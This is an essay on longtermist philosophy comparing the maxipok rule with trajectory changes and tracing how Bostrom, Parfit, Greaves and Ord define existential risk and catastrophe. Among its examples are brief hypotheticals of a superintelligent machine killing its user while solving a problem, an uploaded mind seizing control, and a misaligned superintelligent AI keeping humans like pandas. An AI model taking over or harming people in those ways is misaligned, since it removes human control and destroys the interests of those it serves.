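# Maxipok and trajectory changes: preventing catastrophe versus improving the long-term future

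## Two ways to make the long-term future better

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to prevent a catastrophe that would end human history or permanently ruin its prospects, or they can try to make the future go better assuming no such catastrophe happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, proposed "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for altruists who take the first approach: maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The broader idea of improving the future's course is called "trajectory change". Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that the general course of our descendants' development over millions of years or more matters most. Keeping them alive is one way to affect that course, but there may be others.

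A hypothetical foundation can fund only one of two projects. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next few centuries, and the future will be worth 100 units if it does and nothing if it dies out. Project A would raise the chance of survival to 81%. Project B would leave that chance unchanged but make the future worth 102 units if humanity survives.

We can compare the projects by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The total is 80 with neither project, 81 with Project A and 81.6 with Project B, so B is slightly better. But if B could only raise the value of the surviving futures to 101 units, its total would be 80.8 and A would be better. Which kind of project is better therefore depends on how much each can achieve with the same money, and nobody knows the real numbers very well.

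### The ideas behind the comparison

The total in that example is an expected value, which is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Expected value is a tool for choosing under uncertainty. Defining the "units" also requires a theory of what makes outcomes good.

Total utilitarianism is the simplest such theory. On this view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, no matter when they live. A new happy life adds to the sum just as extra happiness in an existing life does. Since the future could contain vastly more people than the present, a total utilitarian will think both A and B could do enormous good.

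Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what we do now. Strong longtermism says they are the most important. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where "far future" means everything from about a century onwards. They start from total utilitarianism and expected value, then argue that their conclusion still holds under various departures from both. Longtermism doesn't by itself choose between A and B. Greaves and MacAskill treat preventing extinction as one way of doing good and influencing which lasting state a surviving civilisation ends up in as another.

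Person-affecting views are the main rival to total utilitarianism here. On these views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse *for* somebody. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that this idea fails when our choices affect who will exist, and later illustrated the problem in a talk. Suppose we could all live for a thousand years, but only if we never had children. Everyone accepts, everyone eventually dies, and human history ends. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing bad has happened, because the outcome was worse for nobody. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken.

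Person-affecting views threaten Project A, and the strict version also threatens Project B. In the same talk, Parfit imagines a community choosing a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming and greatly lowers the quality of life several centuries later. The choice of policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the two policies eventually lead to entirely different people. Those who live badly under the cheap policy would never have existed under the other one, so as long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem and took it as a decisive reason to reject the strict view.

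Milder views differ over which of the two projects they support. Someone might think that, if equally many people will exist either way, it is worse if those people are worse off, but give no weight to adding happy people to the world. They would have a reason to fund B but, as far as future generations go, no reason to fund A. Parfit's later proposal supports both. He suggested that an outcome is in one way worse if it is less good for the people in it than the alternative would have been for the people who would have lived instead. On that principle, ending human history is very bad, because existence would have been good for a great many people.

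### Survival as the stake

Before Bostrom's work, the best-known arguments about the long-term future were about extinction, and nuclear weapons prompted two of them within about a year of each other.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second. He expected most people to think the opposite, since nearly all the deaths already occur in the war that kills 99%.

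Parfit's reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the last 1% die too, human history ends, when everything so far might have been only a tiny part of it. Parfit says that if the whole possible history were a day, what has happened up to now would be a fraction of a second (five thousand years out of a billion works out to a bit under half a second).

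Parfit's comparison depends on the assumption that the survivors would recover and the rest of human history would follow. Without that assumption, the gap between 99% and 100% is much smaller. If the remaining 1% lived on in small bands for a few thousand years and then died out, the war that killed 99% would have been nearly as bad as the war that killed everyone.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had reached a similar conclusion by counting the people who would never get to live if humanity went extinct. He was writing about what came to be known as nuclear winter, the cold and dark that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. He put the threshold for triggering it very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and quoted a group of biologists who could not exclude human extinction. He was replying to people who had left out future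 generations when they argued that nuclear winter made nuclear war only about ten times worse, since earlier estimates of the dead already ran to several hundred million.

Sagan estimated the number of future people at 500 trillion. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of around 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 consecutive lifetimes, and with five billion people alive at any time, roughly the world population of the early 1980s, that makes 500 trillion people. Dividing this by 500 million deaths in a "smaller" nuclear war gives Sagan's other figure, that the stakes are a million times greater for extinction.

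Sagan's total is not a forecast, and it depends mostly on the assumed ten million years. Greaves and MacAskill cite a more cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, a fifth of Sagan's total, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species. For a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, the same set of estimates gives 10³⁶ future lives. Doubts about whether we will survive have a limited effect on the expected number, because even a 50% chance of no future people only halves it.

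In his book *The end of the world* (1996), John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, examined the ways humanity might go extinct. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, lists them as nuclear and biological war, disease, asteroids, nanotechnology, computers, disastrous physics experiments and an unwillingness to rear children. Another group, headed "risks from philosophy", includes Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts.

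Leslie's probabilities are one well-read person's hunches. Bracewell quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". In an article written just before the book came out, Leslie said that looking at the dangers one by one had suggested a risk of about 5%, which he then raised to 40%. Bracewell's complaint seems fair that Leslie had all the materials for a proper combined estimate but instead reported what he felt inclined to say.

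The doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised, raised Leslie's estimate from 5% to 40%. By Leslie's reckoning, about one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If the species dies out soon, our place in the sequence of all humans is ordinary, but if it fills the galaxy, we are among the very earliest, perhaps fewer than one in ten million of the total. Leslie held that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional, and so should take early extinction more seriously. Bracewell found the reasoning weak, and whether it works is much disputed. The argument concerns how many people there will be, not how well they will live.

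Leslie also complained that many philosophers taught that merely possible people cannot have anything like a right to be born, and that the end of all intelligent life would therefore be no tragedy. He counted such doctrines as another danger to the species, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

### How good did they expect the future to be?

These arguments work only if the future is worth having. If surviving futures in the example were worth minus 100 units, because they contained more misery than happiness, Project A would lower the expected value from minus 80 to minus 81 by making survival more likely. Project B would still help, because it would make a bad future slightly less bad.

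Sagan's figure of 500 trillion counts future people but doesn't measure how well they would live. He did mention other measures of the loss, such as culture and science, but he assumed that these would continue too. Leslie came closer to the question of how well lives go when he discussed people who would welcome computers replacing humanity because computers could be happier and smarter. He objected that it was far from clear that computers would be conscious, and that without consciousness they would not have lives worth living. He therefore thought that one kind of successor might be worthless, but his main concern was still whether humans would last. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) thought that humans would probably start to spread across the galaxy if they lasted a little longer.

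In 1984 Parfit claimed that two very different groups would share his view of the three outcomes. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others, who think that the mere sum of happiness has little value and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would mourn the lost achievements, because the highest ones lie ahead. Both groups assume that the future goes well, but the second group assumes more, because a humanity that survived for a billion years without further progress would lose most of what this group values. Parfit thought it "not irrational to have high hopes" for his own field, secular ethics, because it was so young.

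Parfit returned to the subject in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). He wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He was also inclined to think that the past had been worth it, because the parts of history he knew about contained more happiness than suffering. He was hopeful about the future, but wrote only that our descendants *might* make it very good. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out that "might" falls far short of "will". A pessimist can accept everything Parfit says about our potential and still expect us to waste it. Mogensen also cites philosophers who doubt that survival is desirable at all, some because of the suffering in human lives and others because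 of what humans do to animals.

Parfit's practical conclusion was still about survival. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, describes two reasons someone might think our time is so pivotal. One is an unusually high risk of extinction. The other is that some new technology may soon let whoever holds power fix their values in place for good, which would matter even if nobody died. Parfit's stated reason was extinction. In the 2011 passage that MacAskill quotes, he wrote, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." In the third volume, published in 2017 after his death, Parfit again put the risks to survival first among the things that now matter. A paragraph later he added that we shall increasingly have the power to make life good. He seems to have treated that as a task for survivors, and he did not ask whether anyone should be working on it now.

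### Three questions

"Will humanity make it?" can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them.

Sagan and Leslie were asking whether humanity would survive. The answer depends partly on who counts as humanity. Parfit wrote of "descendants or successors", and Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. If unconscious machines replaced conscious humans, as Leslie imagined, that would be extinction on any of these readings.

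One way to improve the long-term future is to avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so people can survive an existential catastrophe. He said in 2012 that most discussion had dealt only with extinction.

The *value given no catastrophe* is how good the future will be if there is no existential catastrophe. It could be anything from fairly good to the best achievable, and Project B is an attempt to raise it.

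Parfit's war shows how the answers come apart once his assumption about recovery is made explicit.

| What happens | Does humanity survive? | Existential catastrophe? | How good is the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war kills everyone | No | Yes | There is no human future |
| The war kills 99% and the survivors never rebuild | Yes | Yes | Permanently and drastically worse than it could have been |
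| The war kills 99% and the survivors rebuild fully | Yes | No | Still open |
| Peace | Yes | No, unless something else goes wrong | Still open |

The second row causes most of the confusion. When Mogensen writes about "the value of the future", he means its average value given that humans survive to some date, which includes futures in which they survive in the ruins of civilization. The value given no existential catastrophe excludes those futures. The same project can therefore be classified in two ways. Helping the survivors of a war rebuild does not prevent extinction if they would have survived anyway, so someone who sorts projects by their effect on survival will count it as making the future better, while in Bostrom's terms it prevents an existential catastrophe.

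## How existential risk came to include survival with a ruined future

Survivors of Parfit's war who never rebuild might live on for a very long time, but Bostrom has classed their fate with extinction ever since he introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

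The second half of that definition came from a grid in which Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humanity and its successors) and by whether the victims could recover or cope. If they couldn't, he called the risk "terminal". His examples of a terminal outcome for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. Someone serving a life sentence is alive but has lost most of the life they could have led. An existential risk is a terminal risk for all of humanity, so it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of the future it could have had, as well as extinction.

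This scheme classifies risks by whether humanity could recover, however horrible the event. Bostrom counted both a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A much milder regime could be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever and closed off most of what humanity might have done.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

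The 2002 paper has four classes of existential risk, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

A bang is extinction in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

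In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. For instance, civilisation might collapse and fail to recover because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals.

A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines that the first person to copy their mind onto a computer keeps improving the copy until it is so much cleverer than everyone else that it can take over. If the copy is selfish, the future will reflect one mind's tastes.

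In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises, but competition rewards those who spend nothing on unproductive activities, and the things we value gradually disappear or nearly disappear. Bostrom called the people who lose this competition "hobbyists". He thought protecting them might be impossible without coordination at the highest level, because any society that subsidised its hobbyists would lose out to societies that didn't.

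Bostrom compared these classes without giving a separate probability for any of them. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. He thought shrieks had "substantial probability". He considered the evolutionary whimper a weighty concern for long-term strategy, but thought conquest by aliens, another whimper, could be left to later generations because nobody can do anything about it now. His subjective view was that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster as a whole below 25%. He therefore took two of the three survivable classes, shrieks and whimpers, seriously from the start. He played down crunches, which include the ruined, post-collapse world that most people probably picture first.

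These classes sort outcomes rather than causes, so badly programmed superintelligence appears in the paper twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues the wrong goals. Someone trying to prevent it would be reducing both risks and might never need to decide which was the bigger worry.

### Technological maturity

Bostrom revised the definition in his 2012 paper, which *Global Policy* published in 2013. The first half now covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". The second half, here called the curtailed-potential clause, covers "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

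The definition includes the word "premature" because everything ends eventually. If our descendants last until the universe runs out of usable energy, and have realised a reasonably large part of their potential by then, Bostrom counts that as an "existential success". The word "desirable" adds a value judgement to the definition itself, where previously only some of the classes had included one.

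Bostrom also replaced posthumanity with *technological maturity*. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. It doesn't have to use every technology, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy any it chose. His examples include self-replicating probes that settle space, the redesign of human biology, and artificial minds that can feel. The four new classes depend on whether humanity reaches this point and in what condition.

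| Class | What happens | Closest class from 2002 | Needs a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch | No |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Shriek, or the evolutionary whimper | Yes |
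| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Conquest by aliens | Yes |

Permanent stagnation can take the form of a collapse without recovery, a plateau somewhere above the present level, or an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom says that people might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so a plausible account of permanent collapse has to explain why they don't. The endless cycle is even harder to believe. Something would have to bring down civilisation every time it reached a certain level without ever killing off the species, and no civilisation could learn from the failures before it.

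In Bostrom's account of flawed realization, a future is *dismally* flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and *irremediably* flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right later. His main example, a rich, capable civilisation of unconscious machines, is close to Leslie's worry. The civilisation's minds could also be conscious but much less happy than they might have been, or very happy but without some other crucial ingredient of a good future. In another variant, the future starts out excellent but is bound to degenerate, perhaps because humanity has split into factions that can never reunite.

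Bostrom included subsequent ruination mainly for completeness. We can influence what happens after technological maturity only by helping humanity reach it in good shape, and that already means avoiding the other classes of existential risk.

### The genie and the happy stay-at-homes

Someone with no moral opinions could work out whether humanity had died out early or stopped short of technological maturity, but identifying a flawed realization requires a view about what would have been worth having.

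Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, one serious existential risk would remain. Humanity might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed. This could happen without a war or accident, and the people living in that future might never notice the flaw.

Almost everyone would agree that a few people living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with advanced technology unused around them, would be a catastrophe if nobody ever reversed it. Other cases depend heavily on what one values. Bostrom suggests in a note that a mature civilisation that did nothing for suffering wild animals might count as a flawed realization, if helping them is important enough. In 2002 he left open whether a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive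 today. If it does, even a smooth arrival at posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of us would have died first.

The two factual classes have the opposite problem, because they include outcomes that may not be bad. Bostrom accepts this for extinction, counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even if it is relatively benign under some theory of value. He says the definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

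Stagnation is a more awkward case for Bostrom's classification. People who stayed on Earth with roughly today's technology and lived happily for hundreds of millions of years would never reach technological maturity, so by his classification they would have suffered an existential catastrophe. He seems to accept this conclusion at least partly, since he writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

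In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant way of studying existential risk, which they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach", defines the subject by the loss of very large amounts of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethical assumptions. They argue that most people don't hold those assumptions, although researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a related complaint, that ideas which started as rough heuristics have become fixed in the vocabulary and now draw people away from calculating expected values.

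The criticism is a reasonable objection to the label. A total utilitarian has a straightforward reason to think that the happy stay-at-homes have missed out on something enormous, but calling their future a "catastrophe" shouldn't settle the matter for everyone else. Bostrom tried to broaden the case in 2012. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves our loyalty, and suggested that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Those are good reasons to avoid extinction or collapse, but much weaker reasons to object to contented people who keep their traditions going and never leave home.

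### Losses that never stop

Bostrom puts a flawed future in the same category as extinction because of how long it could last. The total loss from an inefficiency is the amount lost each year multiplied by the number of years, and humanity's future could be astronomically long.

Suppose a civilisation of constant size lasts for a billion years and always wastes 1% of what it could achieve. Over its lifetime, it loses as much as it could have achieved in ten million years. If its founders could have prevented the waste by accepting half their normal welfare for a thousand years, they would have lost the equivalent of only 500 years. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's remark that a temporary dip in welfare might be well worth it for a *slightly* more efficient long-term future.

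The case is even stronger for a civilisation that spreads through space. It would start with one planet and perhaps some of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, Bostrom thinks it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually get, so how well it does early on hardly affects the total. He calls a delay of several million years "brief", and says it is far more important to set up a civilisation that will later use its vast resources well.

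But this reasoning covers much more than the definition does. Over a billion years, small flaws matter as well as dismal ones. A civilisation that wastes 1% of its potential loses a gigantic amount in absolute terms, yet it keeps 99% of its value, which nobody would call a drastic curtailment of its potential. Beckstead later complained that Bostrom's focus left out smaller changes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) likewise questions why anyone who already looks beyond extinction to outcomes humanity survives should consider only the drastic losses.

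### Where "drastic" begins

Bostrom never put a number on "drastically". The philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, also chose not to set a precise threshold. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". These are two different conditions, since a future that keeps 40% of its potential has lost the greater part of it but still has more than "very little" left. In online discussions, some longtermists have taken a drastic loss to mean about nine-tenths of the future's value, while others would include a loss of one-tenth.

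Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is more explicit. She suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable, and she accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. She measures the loss as a fraction of the expected value of humanity's future before the event, whereas Bostrom uses "dismally" to compare a future with what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

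The difference matters a good deal. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, immediate extinction is worth zero, and the future's expected value is currently 40.

| Value of the future | Loss compared with the best future | Loss compared with the current expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 87.5% |
| 15 | 85% | 62.5% |
| 60 | 40% | None, because it is better than expected |

If a catastrophe means losing more than 90% of the value, only the future worth 5 is a catastrophe compared with the best future, and none of the three is compared with the current expectation. If the threshold is 50%, the futures worth 5 and 15 are catastrophes under both comparisons. The future worth 60 is not a catastrophe in any of these cases.

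Any such threshold gives strange results for futures close to it. If the best future is worth 100 units and the threshold is a 90% loss, a project that raises the value of the future from 9 to 11 prevents an existential catastrophe but gains only 2 units. A project that raises it from 60 to 90 gains 30 units but counts only as a non-drastic trajectory change. These results matter little if hardly any futures have intermediate value, which is a separate dispute.

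### What is possible and what is likely

Someone can have the potential to be a fine violinist and never pick up a violin. If humanity's potential is like that, a civilisation could keep all its potential and still be almost certain to waste it.

Greaves considers what happens if "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible. Her test case is a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown by rebels and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the rebels succeed and 5 if they don't. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, even though the expected value of the future is now only about 6 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 5). Greaves thinks, plausibly, that the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of escape. She adds that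 almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since even an extinct humanity could in principle reappear through a random quantum fluctuation.

Potential could mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best course open to it, an idea Ord mentions in a note to his book. Greaves rejects this definition because humanity's failure to follow the best course is what makes many of the worrying scenarios catastrophic. For example, a permanent dictatorship looks harmless if we assume that everyone, including the dictator, will behave as well as possible from now on.

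Greaves concludes that the sensible meaning of potential is expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, had already proposed a definition along those lines, although Ord returned to "potential" in his book five years later. Leaving out some technicalities, Greaves's preferred version counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

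Here E(now) is the expected value of the world on the evidence we have, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, E(X) is what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct, and α is the threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9. With the earlier numbers, the dictatorship with the narrow escape route lowers the expected value from 40 to about 6, a loss of 85%. It is therefore a catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if α is 0.9.

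If we judged events by how things actually turn out, helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe, because it might change who is later born and, through a chain of accidents, lead to a dictatorship a century later. Using expected value avoids that result, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When the public finds out, the outlook suddenly seems far worse, but the discovery hasn't made anything worse. She therefore asks what an event would bring about if it happened, rather than what we would conclude from learning that it had happened. She thinks this approach is preferable but doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for it.

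Defining existential catastrophe by expected value also means that a huge loss may not count as one if it was expected. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and we expect and get a future worth 40. Humanity has missed out on 60% of the value of the best future, but there need not have been any event that sharply lowered our expectations, and so there need not have been an existential catastrophe.

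Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that expected value can also be used to define the opposite of an existential catastrophe. They call an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe", and the chance of something extremely good happening "existential hope". If the rebels overthrow the dictatorship against the odds, we can say that an existential catastrophe was followed by a eucatastrophe.

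Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same work. Suppose humanity has an even chance of setting up good global institutions, and the future is worth 90 if it does and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 50. Success would add 40 and failure would take away 40. If losing at least half of the expected value counts as an existential catastrophe, then failure is one, and success is large enough to be a eucatastrophe, so making success more likely does both. Greaves points out that this symmetry disappears when one result is nearly certain. If the chance of success were already 99%, the expected value would be 89.2, so success would add less than 1 while failure would take away almost 80.

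### Worse than extinction

The curtailed-potential clause puts a future of mass suffering in the same category as a painless extinction, although the two differ greatly in value on most views that give suffering any weight.

Bostrom knew that the 2012 version of his grid had no category for fates worse than death. Its scale of severity ends at "crushing", which covers death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. In a note he observes that some theories of value recognise conditions much worse than death, so the scale could be extended to "hellish" severity, but he says the paper won't explore the possibility. He also defines a dismally flawed future as one that realises only a small part of the available value, which is an odd description of a world that would be better empty. He had run into the same difficulty in 2002, when he wrote that a world run by one selfish uploaded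 mind might at worst be "worse than worthless" but still classed it as a shriek.

Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth zero and a future of mass suffering is worth minus 200. A project that replaces a 1% chance of mass suffering with a 1% chance of extinction raises expected value by 2, while one that replaces a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of the good future raises it by only 1. But the first project leaves the total probability of existential catastrophe unchanged, so it has no value under maxipok. Bostrom allowed that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, but his definition doesn't rank them by severity.

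Writers who prioritize preventing suffering responded with their own category, "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats existential and suffering catastrophes as overlapping but not identical. A permanent tyranny that tortures most of its subjects across the galaxy is both, while a painless extinction is only an existential catastrophe.

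In an example she admits is unrealistic, Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture and have no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, so a definition based purely on expected value includes this case, while one that requires permanence excludes it. Greaves sees some reason to exclude it, because the cases people actually worry about involve lasting damage. Excluding it may help keep attention on realistic dangers, but it means leaving out a case for being temporary, even though it could be as bad as extinction.

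Greaves starts from the idea that an existential catastrophe is anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. That standard picks out terrible events only if extinction is terrible, which people who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may well deny. She thinks they would still want a category for things like a permanent totalitarian takeover, but they would need a different standard for it.

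### The term in use

The official meaning of "existential risk" includes survival in a future of almost no value. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a misaligned superintelligent AI keeps some humans alive much as we conserve giant pandas. In ordinary usage, though, the term still tends to mean extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction among distinctions that are "arguably obvious" but that people often overlook. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives Bostrom's full definition and notes that it also covers irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". It then explains that it may use "existential risk" interchangeably with the risk of extinction, which is reasonable for a review about extinction.

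More surprisingly, Bostrom also used estimates of extinction alone to support a figure for total existential risk. He wrote in 2012 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%. The note supporting that range cites an informal poll of mainly academic experts, whose median estimate for extinction was 19%, and the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century.

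## The maxipok rule and the argument behind it

Bostrom proposed maxipok in the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk". Bostrom advised people acting for humanity as a whole to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The 2012 version is almost the same, but it uses the terms "OK outcome" and "existential catastrophe" and is aimed at people acting out of "impersonal concern", which extends to everyone who might exist in the future as well as those already alive.

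Both papers call maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. The rule is meant to help altruists set priorities. Bostrom worried that they would waste their limited money and effort on "feel-good projects". Reducing existential risk feels less rewarding, since no one is yet suffering from the catastrophe it would prevent.

In 2002 he also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone who follows maxipok satisfices about outcomes but maximises the probability of an acceptable one. Under the rule, any future without an existential catastrophe is acceptable, and an excellent future counts for no more than a barely acceptable one.

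If none of the surviving futures counts as an existential catastrophe, the hypothetical foundation would follow maxipok by choosing Project A, which makes survival more likely, however much Project B would improve those futures. Even if B doubled the value of survival from 100 units to 200, for an expected value of 160 against A's 81, the foundation would still have to choose A. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, and this should obviously be one. But Bostrom explained the rule's limits by pointing to other moral aims, and didn't mention that some OK outcomes might be far better than others.

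Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction. For example, a change in the basic state of empty space could already be spreading towards us at the speed of light from a distant galaxy. So whatever we do, the worst case is that we are all about to die, and under maximin we should choose whatever would be best if that were true. Bostrom concluded that a follower of maximin should start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids this because it depends on the probability of disaster, which we may be able to change.

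### Speed or safety

In 2003, Bostrom made his main argument for prioritizing the reduction of existential risk. At first, the argument seems to support a different priority, settling space as fast as possible.

Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so every year of delay in settling space loses some of those potential lives. Bostrom called this loss "astronomical waste" and estimated its size for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

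He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each might power computers running at 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means around 10³⁸ fewer lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ per second.

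Some people doubt that a simulated brain would be a person, so Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion potential lives. On either estimate, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could, so a utilitarian should apparently put everything into speeding up technological progress.

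Bostrom replied that a delay loses a small fraction of the future's value, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If a civilisation would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable, starting ten million years late loses 1% of its total value. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that it never starts reduces its expected value by the same amount. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

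The figure depends a little on how likely we are to succeed anyway. If the chance is 80%, raising it to 81% is worth a delay of about 12 million years in the billion-year example, because a delay matters only if humanity succeeds. In practice, we could probably change the date by years or decades. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the future, so it would be worth accepting if it increased our chance of success by more than about a millionth of a percentage point.

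Bostrom therefore said that a standard utilitarian's first four priorities should all be reducing existential risk. He thought many non-utilitarians should agree, including those who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. The argument assumes that value adds up across people and counts equally whenever it occurs, though he thought it could still hold if both assumptions were relaxed somewhat.

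Faster development may sometimes be safer, since a civilisation that develops slowly may spend longer exposed to danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth can shorten a dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it adds some risk in the near term. That would be a reason to hurry for the sake of safety, rather than to reduce the amount of starlight wasted in the meantime.

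### Whether, when and how well

The 2003 argument compares changing *whether* humanity settles space with changing *when* it does. It leaves out changing how well people live there.

Bostrom assumed that future people's lives would be worth living, which he considered a weak assumption. People commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to provide them, and a life "worth living" could be anything from barely tolerable to wonderful.

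The reasoning that favours safety over speed also favours quality over speed, because a civilisation that lasts a billion years and always wastes 1% of its potential loses as much value as one that starts ten million years late. Bostrom's calculation is a strong reason not to care much about speed, but it doesn't show how to choose between the foundation's two projects.

His 2012 paper added a comparison between reducing existential risk and ordinary good deeds, such as saving lives today. He began with a cautious estimate in which nobody leaves Earth. If a billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. On these numbers, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

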